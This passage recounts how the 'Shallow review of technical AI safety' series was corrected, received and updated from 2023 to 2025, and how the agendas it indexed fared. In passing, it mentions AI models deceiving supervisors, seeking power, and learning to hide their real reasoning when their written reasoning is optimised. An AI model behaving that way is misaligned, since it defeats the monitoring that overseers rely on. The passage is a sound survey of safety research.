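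Other mistakes probably came from guessing. The review originally listed three to six people for the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical work on what an aligned agent would be. Someone from the project replied that it had about two full-time employees "and another major contributor", and that two funders were missing. The entry now lists both funders and two full-time equivalents, a count that may be slightly too low because it seems to leave out the other contributor.

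The review also mistakenly credited MIRI with funding a project on how optimising for an imperfect measure can go catastrophically wrong, because the researcher worked there. He explained on LessWrong that he had reduced his hours at MIRI to do the work, and that the Long-Term Future Fund had paid for it several months afterwards. He also thought the project belonged with research on optimisation, where the review now lists it. A misspelt surname in the Anthropic entry, which was put down to "my poor memory" in a reply, has also been corrected.

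The people concerned reported all of these errors, which they could do because they read LessWrong. Mistakes about people who didn't read the post, or who couldn't discuss their employer's staffing in public, were much less likely to be reported. Corrections therefore cluster around small projects whose members use the forum, and an entry without corrections is not necessarily more accurate.

The one remaining documented error is a misreading. The review lists a comment by Nate Soares of MIRI as a critique of the Open Agency Architecture, but a LessWrong reader pointed out that Soares was summarising part of the plan and had said so. Leech's Alignment Forum text still listed the comment as the plan's only critique in April 2025.

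## Reception, later editions and how its claims held up

The review was popular on LessWrong, where Gavin Leech's post received about 350 karma (the site's voting score) and 73 comments. A moderator curated it, or selected it for wider promotion, because they thought such overviews were valuable and the opinions in this one "overall seemed pretty good to me". The moderator also thought such posts should come out every few months.

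LessWrong's users vote each year on which older posts have held up. The shallow review came 46th in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, where it is listed as number 45 because the list starts at zero. Users nominated 662 of the 6,264 posts written in 2023, and the top 50 went into the site's "Best of LessWrong" collection. This ranking is better evidence of lasting value than karma, because the 408 voters had at least a year to see whether they went back to the post. But the voters were regulars of one forum, and those with more karma had more voting power.

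There is less evidence of what people did with the review. Someone from MATS, which trains new safety researchers, wrote that the list was "great for our Summer 2024 Program planning". The review had just praised MATS and recommended it to donors, and the commenter thanked Leech for the praise. The comment shows that MATS meant to use the list, but not that it changed any decision. Another commenter, returning after six months away from alignment, found the review useful for setting up a new research agenda. A third said a year later that they had pointed a number of people to it. One reader said they came back to the post to remind themselves which agendas different organisations were pursuing, which is how Leech and Stag meant people to use it.

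AE Studio, a consultancy that pays for its own alignment research, linked to the review in the agenda it published on 18 December 2023 and again in a survey of alignment researchers in February 2024. The links show that AE Studio knew of the review, but not that the review influenced its agenda. There is clearer evidence that AE Studio influenced a later edition. A commenter on the 2023 post had listed "self-other overlap" as a missing agenda, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* includes it in an entry for AE Studio.

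None of this shows that a funder reallocated money, although Leech and Stag opened the review with an argument about allocating resources. One critic thought the series did harm because people mistake its length for a lot of progress. The 2024 reviewers disagreed, but they warned readers that "activity is not the same as progress".

### A wiki or an opinionated survey

Several commenters on the 2023 post wanted something better than a shallow index. One proposed a community wiki where researchers would describe their own work and everyone would help keep it current. The main difficulty was deciding who could add an agenda. As a fallback, the commenter suggested a single post where researchers describe their work in the comments and readers vote on how legitimate each programme seems.

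Another commenter described two ways this could work. Maintainers could run one large shared document, accept nearly every change that researchers made to their own topics, and consider suggestions from anyone else. Or each agenda could have its own document and owner, with a coordinator who reminds owners to update and reassigns a topic if they don't. LessWrong already had wiki pages with edit histories, but it was unclear how to get people to look at new ones. The people behind AI Plans, a site Leech and Stag had listed among the earlier surveys as "mostly irrelevant", replied that they already collected agendas and invited criticism of them.

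Researchers know who works on their own projects and who funds them, so a wiki would be a good way to correct wrong headcounts and add missing funders. It would be a much worse way to judge whether an agenda could work, because each agenda would be described by people who believe in it.

Another commenter wanted an opinionated survey, whose writers would choose one view of the alignment problem and describe every agenda in terms of the assumptions it depends on. The commenter thought the field had enough viewpoints but too little convergence between them. Often nobody could say what two researchers disagreed about, or whether they were discussing the same thing. Such a survey would help, but its writers would have to understand every agenda deeply. They would cover some agendas much better than others, and people with other views would never accept the survey as the standard reference.

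Critiquing every agenda would also take a very long time, judging by one commenter who had needed about 100 hours for each agenda they critiqued. Another commenter said they would have considered writing a deep survey if the shallow one didn't exist. Someone replied that they could still write one, because the two serve different purposes. The reply is right, because a donor can use an index to find out who works on an agenda but not to decide whether to believe in it. If a popular index discourages people from writing deeper surveys, that is a real drawback.

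One commenter expected the 2023 review to be "a rare moment of clarity", because updates take a lot of effort and the map was now "subject to optimization pressure". Once donors and job-seekers rely on a list, researchers have a reason to care about being on it and how it describes their work, so inclusion partly reflects who tried to get on it.

The comments on the 2024 edition contain only mild signs of people pressing for changes that would benefit them. A researcher with no funding asked to be added to its spreadsheet. Another gave a new name for their project so that people could find it by searching. A reader objected that a critique of one agenda was too vague and asked the reviewers to remove it. The reviewers kept it but added the objection in a footnote. These are reasonable requests, and nobody seems to have gamed the list. A wiki would be far more exposed to this pressure, because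 the people with the most to gain would write the entries.

### The 2024 and 2025 editions

Leech signed off in 2023 with "See you in 5 years", but a second edition followed a year later and a third on 17 December 2025. Open Philanthropy and donors on Manifund funded the 2024 edition. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funded the 2025 edition, which Arb Research produced. Tomáš Gavenčiak, whom the 2023 review named in two entries, seems to be a co-author of the 2025 edition, because its text appears on his LessWrong user page.

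| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per entry | Not stated | About one hour | About two hours |
| Information used | Public documents and private correspondence | Public only | Public only |
| Links | About 200 | About 300 | About 800 |
| Headcounts | Mostly single figures | Mostly ranges | Mostly ranges |
| Money | "Resources" of several kinds | Publicly announced funding | Not collected |

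The 2024 reviewers added three fields. The first lists the "orthodox alignment problems" an agenda could help with if it succeeded. The list comes from David Dalrymple, known as davidad, whose own agenda is in the index. It includes the difficulty of specifying human values, the risk that a system's goals generalise badly to new situations, and the risk that a superintelligence fools its human supervisors. The second field, "target case", records how hard a version of alignment the agenda is meant to handle. In the optimistic case, for example, a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers, while in the worst case power-seeking is common and models can deceive people without any practice. The third field records whether the work is mainly engineering, the study of behaviour or of a model's internal algorithms, or mathematics and philosophy.

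These fields are the closest the series has come to the opinionated survey. They show that iterative alignment, which the 2023 review called prosaic alignment, is aimed at the optimistic case and control evaluations at the worst case. People who disagree about those two agendas may really be disagreeing about which case they are in. The list of problems fits some agendas badly. For iterative alignment, the reviewers wrote only that the agenda "implicitly questions this framing".

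The classifications are also guesses based on about an hour's work. A researcher at Dovetail, a small project on the mathematics of agency, rejected the problem the reviewers had assigned to it and said the target case was "definitely not worst-case".

The reviewers dropped the five unscored criteria in 2024, saying they had made their point and the line was clutter. Most headcounts became wide ranges, such as 1–10 or 10–50, which better reflect how little an outsider knows. The 2025 edition has no collected funding figures, which donors needed but which had been among the least reliable fields.

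The later reviewers also looked harder outside LessWrong. The 2024 edition has an entry for the National Science Foundation programme that Leech had largely dismissed in 2023, with $18 million in grants that year. For the 2025 edition, the team searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract. They included "steerability" because some academics use it instead of "alignment". The team also added all the papers of about 120 safety researchers, every Alignment Forum post and a year's worth of Twitter posts. Language models first sorted more than 3,000 links, and people made the final selection.

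The team said that it limited language models to one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. Before publication, ten friends read the draft, and the team asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best. The automation still seems to have introduced a new kind of error. Someone from AE Studio reported that all three papers listed for it had made-up titles, though the links went to its real work. The critique listed in the same entry didn't exist, and its web address was a placeholder. The commenter didn't know how many other sections had the same problem.

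The 2024 edition also repeated an error from the 2023 edition by listing Nate Soares's summary of the Open Agency Architecture as a critique. The reader who had reported the mistake in 2023 posted the same correction again.

The 2025 edition has a website, a spreadsheet, and public code and data. Arb Research's site has an entry for each agenda with its theory of change, approach and some of the people involved, which is easier to use than a very long post. The public data include about 3,300 candidate links, so others can check what the team left out.

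No 2026 edition seems to have come out by early December 2026. The 2025 team was considering updating the review continuously instead of once a year, which would bring it closer to the wiki that readers had asked for. They estimated that the field was growing by about 20% a year and expected a hand-made list to become impractical eventually.

### What became of the agendas

Leech claimed that the live agendas had changed completely in five years. He said he would see in 2028 whether it had happened again, but suspected that "a couple will still be around, this time". The later editions cover the first two of the five years to 2028.

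| 2023 agenda | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | Outcome by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment | Team name in the Graveyard; entry retitled "Automated Alignment Research" | "No named successor" at OpenAI | Team ended, idea absorbed |
| Open Agency Architecture | Cross-reference under guaranteed safe AI | The same | Absorbed |
| Timaeus | Own entry | Main group under "Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability" | Continued |
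| Shard theory | "(Descendents of) shard theory" | No entry | Absorbed |
| Conjecture's cognitive emulation | "Cognitive Software" | No public technical output that year | Renamed, then quiet |
| Redwood's control evaluations | Own entry | "Control", across several organisations | Continued and grew |
| Anthropic's externalised reasoning oversight | No public output | "Chain of thought monitoring" | Renamed |
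| Alignment of Complex Systems group's study of how language models interact | Graveyard | No entry | Ended |

Superalignment is the best example of a team ending while its idea survived. The 2024 reviewers listed only the team's name as dead, and a commenter asked whether the team was gone too. Press reports had said that OpenAI dissolved the team and that its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. According to the commenter, Leike had also said that even before then, OpenAI was failing to provide the computing power it had promised. The $100 million in the 2023 entry therefore estimated the value of a promise that OpenAI may not have kept. A reviewer replied that the agenda was alive elsewhere, and the commenter agreed. By 2025, Arb Research listed Leike as head of a scalable alignment team at Anthropic, and a DeepMind team was working on automated alignment research.

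The Open Agency Architecture became part of a broader programme called guaranteed safe AI, in which an AI system would produce plans or code with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a formal safety specification. The 2024 review still lists Dalrymple, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. The estimated headcount rose from about five people for the original plan to 10–50 for the whole programme, but this doesn't mean that Dalrymple's own design gained supporters, since the 2024 review describes the programme as "a multi-team agenda with some big differences".

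Shard theory changed from a theory of how values form into experiments on training. By 2024 its listed outputs included gradient routing, a way to confine what a network learns to chosen parts of the network. The 2025 edition has no entry for the original theory and lists gradient routing under unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge or behaviour from a model.

Externalised reasoning oversight had no public output in 2024, but the 2025 edition lists 17 outputs under chain of thought monitoring. The method also changed. The 2023 version included penalising a model for dangerous-looking reasoning, but by 2024 an entry on a related agenda recommended leaving the written reasoning unoptimised, because optimising it gives a model an incentive to hide what it is really doing. A year without output is therefore weak evidence that an idea is dead. The same caution applies to Conjecture, whose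 researchers were still working on cognitive emulation in 2024. The 2025 team described the company as active in other ways.

Timaeus changed least. It still aimed to catch dangerous capabilities while they form, and by 2024 it had $700,050 in publicly announced funding. Work on control spread furthest. Redwood had about ten people on it in 2023, and by 2025 the names listed for it included DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Redwood's paper on control came first in the LessWrong vote on 2023 posts.

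These eight are mostly well-known agendas, so they don't give a survival rate for the whole list. But at least seven other entries had the same title in 2025 as in 2023, including natural abstractions, mild optimisation, activation engineering and the learning-theoretic agenda. Leech's guess of a couple of survivors already looks too low, although many agendas could still disappear before 2028.

Titles are an imperfect measure of whether agendas survived. The 2024 reviewers started from the previous year's list, which made old titles more likely to stay. The 2025 team organised agendas more by type of solution and less by who led them, which removed some titles even when the work continued. A title can also stay while the people change. None of the researchers named under activation engineering in 2023 is among the twelve named in 2025, though both lists include only some of the people involved.

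### Two editorial judgements

In the 2023 editorial, Leech wrote with "low confidence" that mechanistic interpretability "probably has its share of people by now". More people joined anyway. The review had estimated that 80 people worked on it, and the 2024 edition estimated more than 100 in its general entry alone. Sparse coding, which tries to break a network's activity into simple, understandable features, has 44 outputs listed in the 2025 edition, more than any other agenda except red-teaming.

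This growth doesn't refute Leech's point that an extra person might do more good elsewhere. The review quotes the opposite view in a footnote, from a writer called Niplav, who compared interpretability to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people and serves as a benchmark for other charities. On this view, interpretability can absorb almost unlimited numbers of people with only slowly diminishing returns, and advocates of other approaches have to show that theirs are better.

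Evidence about results is more useful, and it favours Leech on the most ambitious kind of interpretability. By 2024 the reviewers thought most bottom-up researchers no longer wanted to reconstruct all of a model's algorithms. In 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks for sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, and gave that research lower priority. Arb Research added an entry for "pragmatic interpretability", which uses lighter tools on specific safety problems "rather than pursuing complete mechanistic reverse-engineering". These changes suggest that full reverse engineering had enough people. But they also suggest that interpretability researchers could still do useful work on other problems, so they don't support limiting the whole field.

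The second judgement was that the big labs "seem to be betting the farm on scalable oversight". Leech thought this approach would succeed only if AI capabilities didn't jump suddenly and models didn't irreversibly learn the wrong goals. The judgement was a fair description of OpenAI in late 2023, given how much computing power the company had promised to Superalignment. It was less true of the other labs even then, and two years later it no longer described OpenAI.

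The 2025 edition records no public alignment agenda at OpenAI. DeepMind had a team for amplified oversight, which uses AI to supervise AI, but it was one of seven safety groups. Anthropic's scalable alignment team was one of 13, alongside teams for interpretability, control and model character. The labs' work looks much more like a set of modest bets than one large one, although a list of teams doesn't show how the labs divided their money, and several of the other teams probably also use AI to supervise AI.

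Leech had described that outcome in the next paragraph of the same editorial. He expected the field to "throw together a dozen things which work in sub-AGIs and hope", including training on human feedback, restricted environments, filtered data and "dubiously scalable oversight". This was the better forecast, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the labs had bet everything on one approach.

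Oversight was still an unsolved problem in 2026. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay by an alignment researcher, reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement is too small given the higher stakes. It calls for alignment research to go beyond a single model in a single conversation and to include how to monitor systems with vast numbers of agents.
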